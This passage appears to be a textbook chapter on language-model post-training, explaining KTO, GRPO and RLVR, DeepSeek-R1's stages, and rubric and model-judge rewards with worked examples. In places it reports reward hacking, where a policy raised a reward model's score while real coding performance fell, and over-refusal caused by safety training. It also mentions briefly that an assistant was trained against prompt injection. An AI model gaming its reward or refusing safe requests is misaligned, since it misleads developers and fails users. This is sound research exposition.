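KTO compares each output with a reference point instead of a second output. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People see outcomes as gains or losses relative to some reference point, and usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In KTO, the implied reward of an output is its log-ratio h(y). The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for that prompt, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs. The losses are

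Desirable output: λ_D · [1 − σ(β · (h(y) − z))]

Undesirable output: λ_U · [1 − σ(β · (z − h(y)))]

Training lowers the loss by moving desirable outputs above the reference point, z, and undesirable ones below it. If the policy crudely makes all the desirable outputs more probable, z also rises and cancels the gain.

In principle, the reference point also removes the unknown Z(x). At the best policy, h(y) equals r(x, y) / β − log Z(x), and z is the policy's average of the same quantity. Subtracting z from h(y) leaves the output's reward minus the policy's average reward for that prompt, divided by β. But computing z exactly would require many samples for each prompt. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with an output that belongs to another prompt, averages those log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The whole batch shares this number, so it can't cancel log Z(x),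 which differs from prompt to prompt. Removing even this rough reference point lowered a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. If there is one desirable output for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. For preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more, they suggest shifting the balance toward the undesirable outputs.

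### The two losses on the same outputs

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for a good output and −1 for a bad one. For KTO, let the reference point and both weights be 1.

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, for the pair | −log σ(0.1 × (2 + 1)) = −log σ(0.3) | 0.554 |
| KTO, good output | 1 − σ(0.1 × (2 − 1)) = 1 − σ(0.1) | 0.475 |
| KTO, bad output | 1 − σ(0.1 × (1 + 1)) = 1 − σ(0.2) | 0.450 |

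Before training, all the log-ratios are zero, so the DPO loss is 0.693 and each KTO loss is 0.5. Both losses therefore show an improvement, although their values aren't on the same scale.

If we lower both log-ratios by 3, to −1 and −4, the DPO loss stays at 0.554. With the reference point still at 1, KTO's loss for the good output rises to 0.550 and its loss for the bad one falls to 0.378, so the total rises only from 0.925 to 0.927. KTO therefore protects only slightly better than DPO against falling likelihood, at least with balanced labels and a small β. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that when the learning rate is too high, the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable outputs both decline.

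The methods differ more on wrong labels. Suppose an annotator mislabels a pair, and the "preferred" output has a log-ratio 50 below that of the "rejected" one. With β = 0.1, DPO gives this pair 99% of the maximum gradient weight. KTO gives a "desirable" output 50 below the reference point only 3% of the maximum gradient weight, because its loss curve is flat at both ends. This limits the damage from noisy labels, but KTO also learns little from correctly labelled examples that are hard for the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better when preference data are clean and consistent.

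Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when annotators disagree, the best policy under DPO can favour the minority's choice. At small β, this requires fairly extreme conditions. If 60% of annotators choose A and β is 0.1, the reference model must have made B more than about 58 times as probable as A. The proof compares DPO's best policy with the direction of KTO's update. KTO's update raises A relative to B, but DPO's does too at the start of training. The researchers acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

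### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on seven language models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the target answers in the data. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that step, the models trained with DPO tended to ramble, and KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the four Pythia models.

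One experiment tested whether KTO relied on the pairs by discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama 7B, which left most undesirable ones without a partner. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still beat DPO trained on all the data. Another experiment kept only one output per prompt, which cut the data for Mistral 7B by 72%. KTO's answers won 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO with full pairs. Each figure had a margin of error of nearly four points, so this shows that KTO performed about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it was better.

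Li and colleagues applied the same idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a method called Diffusion-KTO, which computes log-ratios for individual denoising steps. They trained on 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images, and drew 80% of each batch from the desirable ones to offset the imbalance. In a user study with 100 prompts and 300 responses, people preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original model 75% of the time, to supervised fine-tuning 72% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO 69% of the time.

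Results from automatic scorers were more mixed. On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set, Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO 78.4% of the time according to ImageReward and 74.2% according to an aesthetic score. Its win rate was only 53.2% under CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, and 51.6% under HPSv2. On two other sets of prompts, it narrowly lost under both CLIP and HPSv2. Li and colleagues used the published Diffusion-DPO model instead of retraining it under matched conditions, so the differences may not come entirely from the loss function.

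### Were the pairs really unnecessary?

Diffusion-KTO's labels came from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of paired annotations. Li and colleagues labelled an image desirable if it had won at least one comparison, and undesirable otherwise. Users never judged the images individually, so a good image could be labelled undesirable because it lost to a better one, and a bad image could be labelled desirable because it beat a worse one. Most of the KTO experiments on text have the same weakness. Discarding an output's partner before training doesn't fix this, because the label still depends on how the two compared.

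The experiments show that an algorithm can learn without seeing both members of a pair together, but not that a developer who had collected likes and dislikes from the start would have done equally well. Real likes and dislikes would lack the control that pairs provide by comparing outputs for the same prompt, and they would come from users with different standards. But they would also be far more plentiful, which might compensate.

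Li and colleagues ran two small tests with labels that didn't depend on comparisons between images. In one, they labelled images with an aesthetic score of at least 7 desirable and the rest undesirable. In the other, the desirable images were copies with the red channel turned up. The model learned both preferences. This is evidence that KTO can learn from an absolute standard, but a program applied that standard with perfect consistency, which people would not do.

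Later tests have the same gap. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter language model that fills in masked words in any order. LLaDA's exact probabilities are impractical to compute, so the method estimates them from a bound, much as Diffusion-DPO does. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another, both converted from paired data. LLaDA-1.5, trained on about 350,000 pairs, scored 57.2% and 60.3%. However, Jindal and colleagues trained their models on the same datasets that supplied the test prompts, while LLaDA-1.5 learned from a different mix of data.

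Jindal and colleagues also found a limit to KTO's tolerance of unbalanced labels. Removing desirable examples hurt much more than removing undesirable ones, even after they adjusted the weights. A company whose users mostly click when something annoys them would have few desirable examples, which is the more harmful imbalance.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues re-scored the published Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO models with ImageReward. On PartiPrompts, a varied set of test prompts, they scored 0.35 and 0.59 respectively, while InPO, a newer method that extends DPO, scored 0.72. Diffusion-KTO's lead in 2024 was therefore over one early method of learning from pairs, and is weak evidence about the value of pairs in general.

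### Stale data and cyclic preferences

Offline pairs may come from other models and often predate the current policy. As training changes the policy, its outputs look less like the ones people judged, and the data contain no judgements of its new mistakes. The obvious fix is to generate and label new outputs during training, but this requires a judge that is always available.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, and also object to the Bradley-Terry model itself. Suppose three people rank three images as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, so the best Bradley-Terry can do is give every image the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

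An alternative is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose outputs no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the example, that policy produces each image a third of the time. The two approaches can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry gives B the highest score, because B wins the most comparisons overall. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is always to produce A, because A beats each alternative more than half the time. It isn't obvious that people would want A. The equilibrium doesn't reflect how well B does against weaker outputs, which a developer might care about.

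Hu and colleagues' method, Diff.-NPO, approximates such an equilibrium by having the policy compete with its previous version. For each prompt, the policy generates eight images, and five scoring models rank them. The image with the best average rank becomes the preferred output, and the one with the worst becomes the rejected output. The loss is the same as DPO's, but the reference is a blend of the original reference model and the previous policy, and an equal blend worked best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Pick-a-Pic prompts, the trained model beat the original in 78.5% of comparisons, averaged over the five scorers, compared with 74.8% for DPO with fresh samples.

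This result supports the narrow idea of updating the model that the policy is measured against. It doesn't test the argument about cycles. Average ranks put the eight images in a single order, so each group of training labels contains no cycles. The comparison also doesn't measure the harm from stale data, because the DPO baseline used fresh samples too. The same five models labelled the training images and judged the results.

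### Learning from whole lists

Listwise methods still assume that every output has a single score, but try to extract more information from that assumption. The Pick-a-Pic dataset often contains several images for the same prompt. DPO splits them into separate pairs, so it lowers the probability of a good image that happened to lose its only comparison.

Wang and colleagues' method, Diffusion LAIR, uses all the images for a prompt at once. A reward model, PickScore, first scores them, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Subtracting the average share gives each image a weight, positive for the better images and negative for the worse ones. With three images and shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. The loss is

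−Σ wᵢ · sᵢ + (λ / N) · Σ sᵢ²

where N is the number of images and sᵢ is the improvement in denoising error over the reference model, as in Diffusion-DPO. The squared term gives every image a finite target, sᵢ = N · wᵢ / (2λ). With λ = 1, the targets in the example are 0.40, −0.05 and −0.35. The middle image stays almost where it was, and the gap between best and worst can't grow for ever.

To find out which information mattered, Wang and colleagues trained versions with less of it. On PartiPrompts, the full method scored 0.81 on ImageReward. Training only on which image was best gave 0.78, while training on the full order without the gaps between images gave 0.58. The full order was less useful than the winner alone, probably because they spaced the ranks equally, which exaggerates small differences between images and shrinks large ones.

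The full Diffusion LAIR method also beat Diffusion-DPO's 0.35 by a wide margin. But it learned from PickScore's scores, while Diffusion-DPO learned from people's original choices for the same images, so some of the gain may come from more consistent labels. Using PickScore also brings back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, along with any biases in its scores.

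## Rewards checked by rules

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. They kept the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, and replaced the reward model with a function that pays a fixed amount for a correct answer and nothing otherwise:

v(x, y) = α if output y is correct for prompt x, and 0 if it isn't

α was set to 10 after pilot runs. A program like v is called a verifier. RLVR treats the verifier's output as a black-box reward and trains the model with the likelihood-ratio estimator.

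### Automatic, accurate and wanted

People often use "verifiable" without distinguishing three properties of a check. A check is automatic if it runs without a person, and accurate if it correctly decides whether an output meets the stated criterion. The third property is whether that criterion matches what people want from the output. All the checks below are automatic, but they differ in the other two properties.

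| Check | Accurate about its criterion? | Is the criterion what people want? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Almost perfectly | Yes, if the formal statement expresses the intended theorem |
| Final-answer match in mathematics | Mostly, but it may reject a right answer in an unexpected form | Partly, since faulty reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Unit tests for code | Yes, for the inputs tested | Partly, since other inputs, security and readability don't count |
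| Format rule | Yes | Barely, since nonsense can have the right format |
| Word limit | Yes, apart from disputes over what counts as a word | Yes, if the user asked for one, but it is only part of the request |

*What Broke & Why* recommends verifiable rewards because they take little compute, are deterministic, and are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". The proxy often differs from the goal, and the verifier can then accept outputs that fail the intended task (false positives).

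Checks can also be slow. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) distinguishes the fast symbolic checks used for mathematics from the slow ones for code, which have to run the program.

Making these rewards accurate also takes work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known use of RLVR. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct. They included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, on which a random guess earns the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Some programming problems had no public tests, so the researchers asked a language model to write test generators. They then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that caught known faulty ones.

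### One training step

Many RLVR projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the verifier scores them. Suppose there are four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer's group-relative advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

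Correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, A. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. So a mistaken step in a solution that ends correctly also becomes more probable.

Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from the same batch. *DeepSeek-R1* split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 parts and updated the policy after each part. By the later updates, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. To account for this, GRPO computes a ratio ρ for each token, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was written. The quantity to maximise is

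min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the likelihood-ratio estimator with advantages in place of rewards. With ε = 0.2, a token from the correct answer stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token from a wrong answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the token back.

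Clipping comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO. The paper explains that maximising the plain ratio without a constraint would make updates too large. The right limit is a matter of judgement. In one stage, *DeepSeek-R1* set ε to 10 because a low limit can remove the gradient for many tokens. At that setting, a token can become eleven times as probable before clipping applies. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit, because a low one slows the spread of unusual choices even when they succeed. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.2%.

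The last, optional part is the KL penalty. GRPO subtracts β times an estimate of the divergence, which for each token is

π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

If the policy makes a token twice as probable as the reference model does, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR needs this penalty. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it doesn't, because a rule, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory the reference model would use. But the penalty protects abilities that the rule doesn't measure. When Lambert and colleagues weakened it, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all their benchmarks usually fell. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the penalty but made it very small, with a β of 0.001, and replaced the reference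 model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

### When every answer gets the same reward

If all four answers are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, which is 0 or 1 respectively. Every advantage is then 0, so the verifier's scores contribute nothing to the update.

This happens often with hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 85% of the time. With 64 answers, the figure is still 53%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes DAPO's remedy, dynamic sampling, which generates answers to extra prompts and discards groups with equal rewards until the batch is full. This keeps the useful batch the same size but requires more generation. It can't help with a problem the policy never solves.

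### GRPO and PPO

PPO calculates advantages by training a second network, the value network, to predict the finished answer's reward from an unfinished one. If the prediction rises after a particular token, that token gets a positive advantage. In principle, PPO can credit the step that solved the problem rather than the whole answer, as GRPO does.

However, the value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the only reward arrives after the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model may revise or contradict its early reasoning later in a long answer, which makes the final reward even harder to predict from a partial answer. GRPO instead samples several answers to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline, so it does not need a value network.

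GRPO is easier to run than PPO, but its results aren't clearly better. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting of λ, which controls how much the advantages rely on the value network's predictions. With λ set to 1.0, which reduces that reliance, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

### Two biases and their corrections

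The original form of GRPO averages the objective over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Liu and colleagues show that this creates a bias towards long wrong answers. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, dividing by length gives each token of the longer answer a tenth of the penalty. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. DeepSeek's model wrote longer and longer answers during training, which many people took as a sign of improved reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this bias may account for part of the increase. They also found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, some of which predate GRPO.

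Dividing by the standard deviation causes the second bias. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. If 1 or 15 are correct, it is 0.24, and the division multiplies the advantages by about four. This gives very hard and very easy prompts more influence. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimated the effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, measuring difficulty by the success rate of an existing eight-billion-parameter model. The division raised the two extremes' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. A developer might want extra weight on hard problems but has little reason to want it on easy ones.

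Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In the example with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25. In their experiments, this stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining accuracy. DAPO corrects only the length bias, by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token counts equally. It still divides by the standard deviation.

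### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

GRPO and verifiable rewards began separately. When *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, the rewards came from a learned reward model. Training on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each, raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. The model also improved on Chinese mathematics tests that were not part of the training.

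In November, *Tülu 3* introduced the name RLVR and used PPO. Other researchers had already trained models on checked answers in mathematics, and Lambert and colleagues extended the idea to a general-purpose model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They used about 30,000 prompts from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from instructions with checkable constraints. For the eight-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, MATH from 42.0% to 43.7% and IFEval, a test of explicit constraints, from 81.1% to 82.4%. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and a set of safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's gave noisier results and a lower GSM8K score than using the verifier alone.

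*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) relied on the method far more heavily. It trained a model, R1-Zero, from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. Half the reward was for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and half was for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Neither part rewarded a particular way of reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The training took about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at the paper's assumed rental price.

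The paper avoids neural reward models on reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computation and complicates the process. As evidence of reward hacking, it shows a run in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The failure is real, but that model was never meant to judge programs, so the run is weaker evidence against reward models trained to recognise correct solutions, which had worked on a smaller scale in *DeepSeekMath*.

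R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and wrote weakly on open-ended subjects. The released model, R1, was trained in four stages, and the paper's results show which abilities each stage changed. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both use a language model to compare answers to open-ended prompts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
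|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| After fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points but had mixed effects on the open-ended tests. Scores on those tests rose most in the last stage, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. The gains on open-ended tests may be somewhat inflated, because the helpfulness model was trained on another language model's choices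 between answers, and the prompt for those choices followed the format of Arena-Hard, one of the tests.

### How recent recipes combine the two

According to the *RLHF Book*, developers still use large amounts of RLHF even on reasoning models trained with a great deal of RLVR. They differ mainly in how they arrange the two.

Some models are trained on preferences and verifiable rewards in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order as *Tülu 3*, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. For the seven-billion-parameter reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which used a form of GRPO without a KL penalty. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained with RLVR on many tasks together, then on software engineering in a separate stage because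 it is slower to run, and finally with RLHF to improve the quality of interaction.

Six months later, NVIDIA had merged the RLVR and RLHF stages into one in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The software sends each answer to the verifier or reward model for its task. A competitive programming solution, for example, gets a reward of 1 for full credit on the tests and 0 for anything less.

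Other developers train separate specialists and then combine them. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) identify this as the new pattern of 2026. Developers often combine the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that specialist teachers give to each token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on verifiable rewards across many subjects, making twelve specialists from it, and distilling them back into one model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has three specialists: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

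The term RLVR has also become looser. The RLVR stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes chat and safety alongside mathematics and code, although a chat prompt rarely has one correct reply. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) refers to "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards", where a rubric is a list of written criteria that a model usually applies to grade the output.

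It is hard to tell from these recipes which arrangement is best. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* points out that most of them use a mixture of datasets, so their results show only what the whole mixture adds. The paper describes five versions of one model, each trained on a separate set of tasks. Training on software engineering tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

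### In what sense is this alignment?

RLVR aligns a model with whatever its developers can check, not only right answers. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta trained a personal assistant to resist instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages. During reinforcement learning, a fixed rule penalised the model whenever it carried out the action the attacker wanted, while other rewards encouraged it to finish the user's real task. The developers could write such a rule because they had planted the attack and knew exactly which action to look for.

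Training with rewards checked by rules can also improve behaviour that the rules didn't cover. One of the five Nemotron versions learned to follow explicit constraints in single requests, and it scored 8.3 points higher than the original model on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. It followed conditions from earlier messages that the original model often failed to apply when answering the latest one.

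But a rule encodes only the values its author could write down. Readers want reasoning in one language, for example, but no part of R1-Zero's reward depended on this, and the model mixed languages. DeepSeek later added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the coding score. The researchers judged the loss acceptable because people prefer readable reasoning.

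Many aims are hard to put into a rule. For example, a word counter can check the length of a condolence letter but not its tact. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture that accompanies the *RLHF Book*, gives this difficulty as the original reason for learning from people. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that they could not build a dependable reward for writing. They used human annotation to create examples for such tasks, and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

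## Rewards from rubrics and model judges

When no rule can measure the quality of an output, a language model can score it. Researchers call this model a judge or a grader. Developers use its scores as rewards for safety, tone and the quality of advice. Each score is a black-box reward, so PPO and GRPO can use it without changes to the algorithms.

The judge decides something different in each of the four main designs. All four use human judgement, but mostly in the form of written standards and labelled examples.

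| Design | What the judge does | Where human judgement enters | Are pairs needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Picks the better of two answers, following written principles | People write the principles | Yes, but no person compares them |
| Graded rules | Estimates whether each of a fixed set of statements is true of an answer | People write the rules and label some examples to tune the judge | Not for scoring, though ranked answers can help to set the weights |
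| Prompt-specific rubrics | Marks one answer against criteria written for that prompt | People write the criteria, or supply reference answers from which a model writes them | No |
| Generative judges | Reasons in writing, then gives a score or a preference | People label examples that the judge trains on or reads in its prompt | Only if the judge compares answers |

### Principles and graded rules

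*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced human comparisons about harm with comparisons made by a language model. The model used a short list of principles written by people to criticise answers and to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices helped train a reward model. The resulting assistant was fairly harmless, even though its training used no human labels for harm. The method was also meant to produce fewer evasive answers, make the principles more transparent, and let developers change the objective without collecting new labels.

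Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Working at OpenAI, they split a detailed safety policy into simple statements, for example that an answer contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and training uses the sum

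total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

To set the weights w, the team had a model write one ideal answer and three worse ones for each prompt, then fitted w so that the total rewards ranked the answers correctly. This step uses pairs of answers, but no person had to compare them. People labeled only 518 answers, and the researchers used those labels to tune the grader's instructions.

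They compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and with one also trained on human safety comparisons. Team members rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
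| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained with graded rules did only slightly better here than the one trained for helpfulness alone, but the difference was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. By an automatic measure, 69% of the helpfulness-only model's answers were safe, compared with 96% with graded rules and nearly 100% with human comparisons.

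Training on the human comparisons may have worked poorly for safe requests partly because of how the team collected the data. Their first model trained on it refused every safe request, because only a third of the data for such requests included a refusal as a bad example. The team added more of these examples before running the comparison in the table. Graded rules avoid this problem because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

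Rule-based rewards depend on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Smaller graders also led to more needless refusals. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays.

### A rubric for each prompt

One set of rules can cover most refusals, but medical questions need different criteria each time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric and each criterion a weight. The reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

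r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is a curt warning that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Answer B is sympathetic and suggests rest and water, but also recommends the ibuprofen.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
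|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests other ways to ease the headache | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Is sympathetic | 1 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | 5/8 = 0.625 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

If the warning has a weight of 2 instead of 5, A's reward falls to 2/5 = 0.4 and the reward for B, the dangerous answer, rises to 3/5 = 0.6. A gets the higher reward only if the warning weighs more than the other two criteria together.

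GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes such a mistake more harmful. If A and B are the whole group, their advantages are +1 and −1 with the good weights, and −1 and +1 with the bad ones, so B's narrow win changes the policy as much as a wide one would.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers. The best results came from an "implicit" version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This avoids setting weights by hand, but a developer can't see how the judge combined the criteria.

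Compared with a version whose judge gave a score without a rubric or reference answer, the implicit version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, helps explain these gains.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
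|---|---|
| The prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 12-point gain from 23.9% to 35.9%, and turning that answer into a rubric adds about four more points. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the criteria raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so weights may matter less on average than they do in the warfarin example.

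In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain on HealthBench may reflect answers that suit this grader. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative judge, unlike an ordinary reward model, generates reasoning before its verdict and can accept instructions, examples or earlier human opinions in its prompt. Developers can therefore either train the judge on human labels or put the labels in its prompt.

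*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on AI agents that send messages for a user and may reveal private details. For 1,350 invented scenarios, 599 people compared two responses, marked what each one leaked or left out, and explained their choices.

The trained judge learned to predict leak labels and people's preferences, and it wrote a short line of reasoning before each verdict. The other judge was a frozen copy of the starting model that read the human annotations for the same scenario each time it scored new responses. With either judge, the policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and the judge compared all six pairs in both orders. Each response's reward was its average margin over the other three.

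The table gives the percentage of test responses that neither leaked private information nor omitted something the task needed. It also includes results for an earlier reward, which is computed by searching responses for listed strings.

| Model | Before training | String matching | Trained judge | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9 | 24.1 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
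| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1 | 21.9 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

With the trained judge, policies often avoided leaks by leaving out useful information. Nemotron's leak rate fell from 56.1% to 27.8%, but its omission rate rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. With the annotations, its leak rate fell almost as far, to 28.6%, and its omission rate fell slightly, to 51.2%.

This doesn't prove that annotations work better in a prompt than in a model's weights. The prompted judge had written explanations and omission labels, but the trained judge was given neither the explanations nor the labels, which the researchers thought too sparse to learn from. The judges that scored the test were also given human annotations, which may have favoured the reward that used the same kind of information.

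Without the annotations, however, using the same starting model as a judge made the policy worse. The drawback of using annotations is that people must annotate every training scenario, whereas a trained judge can score new ones.

### Are these rewards still verifiable?

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and an exact check. The formula's reliability depends on how the software computes cⱼ. A string comparison gives the same result for a given answer however the policy changes, but a judge can become less accurate as the policy learns to write unusual answers.

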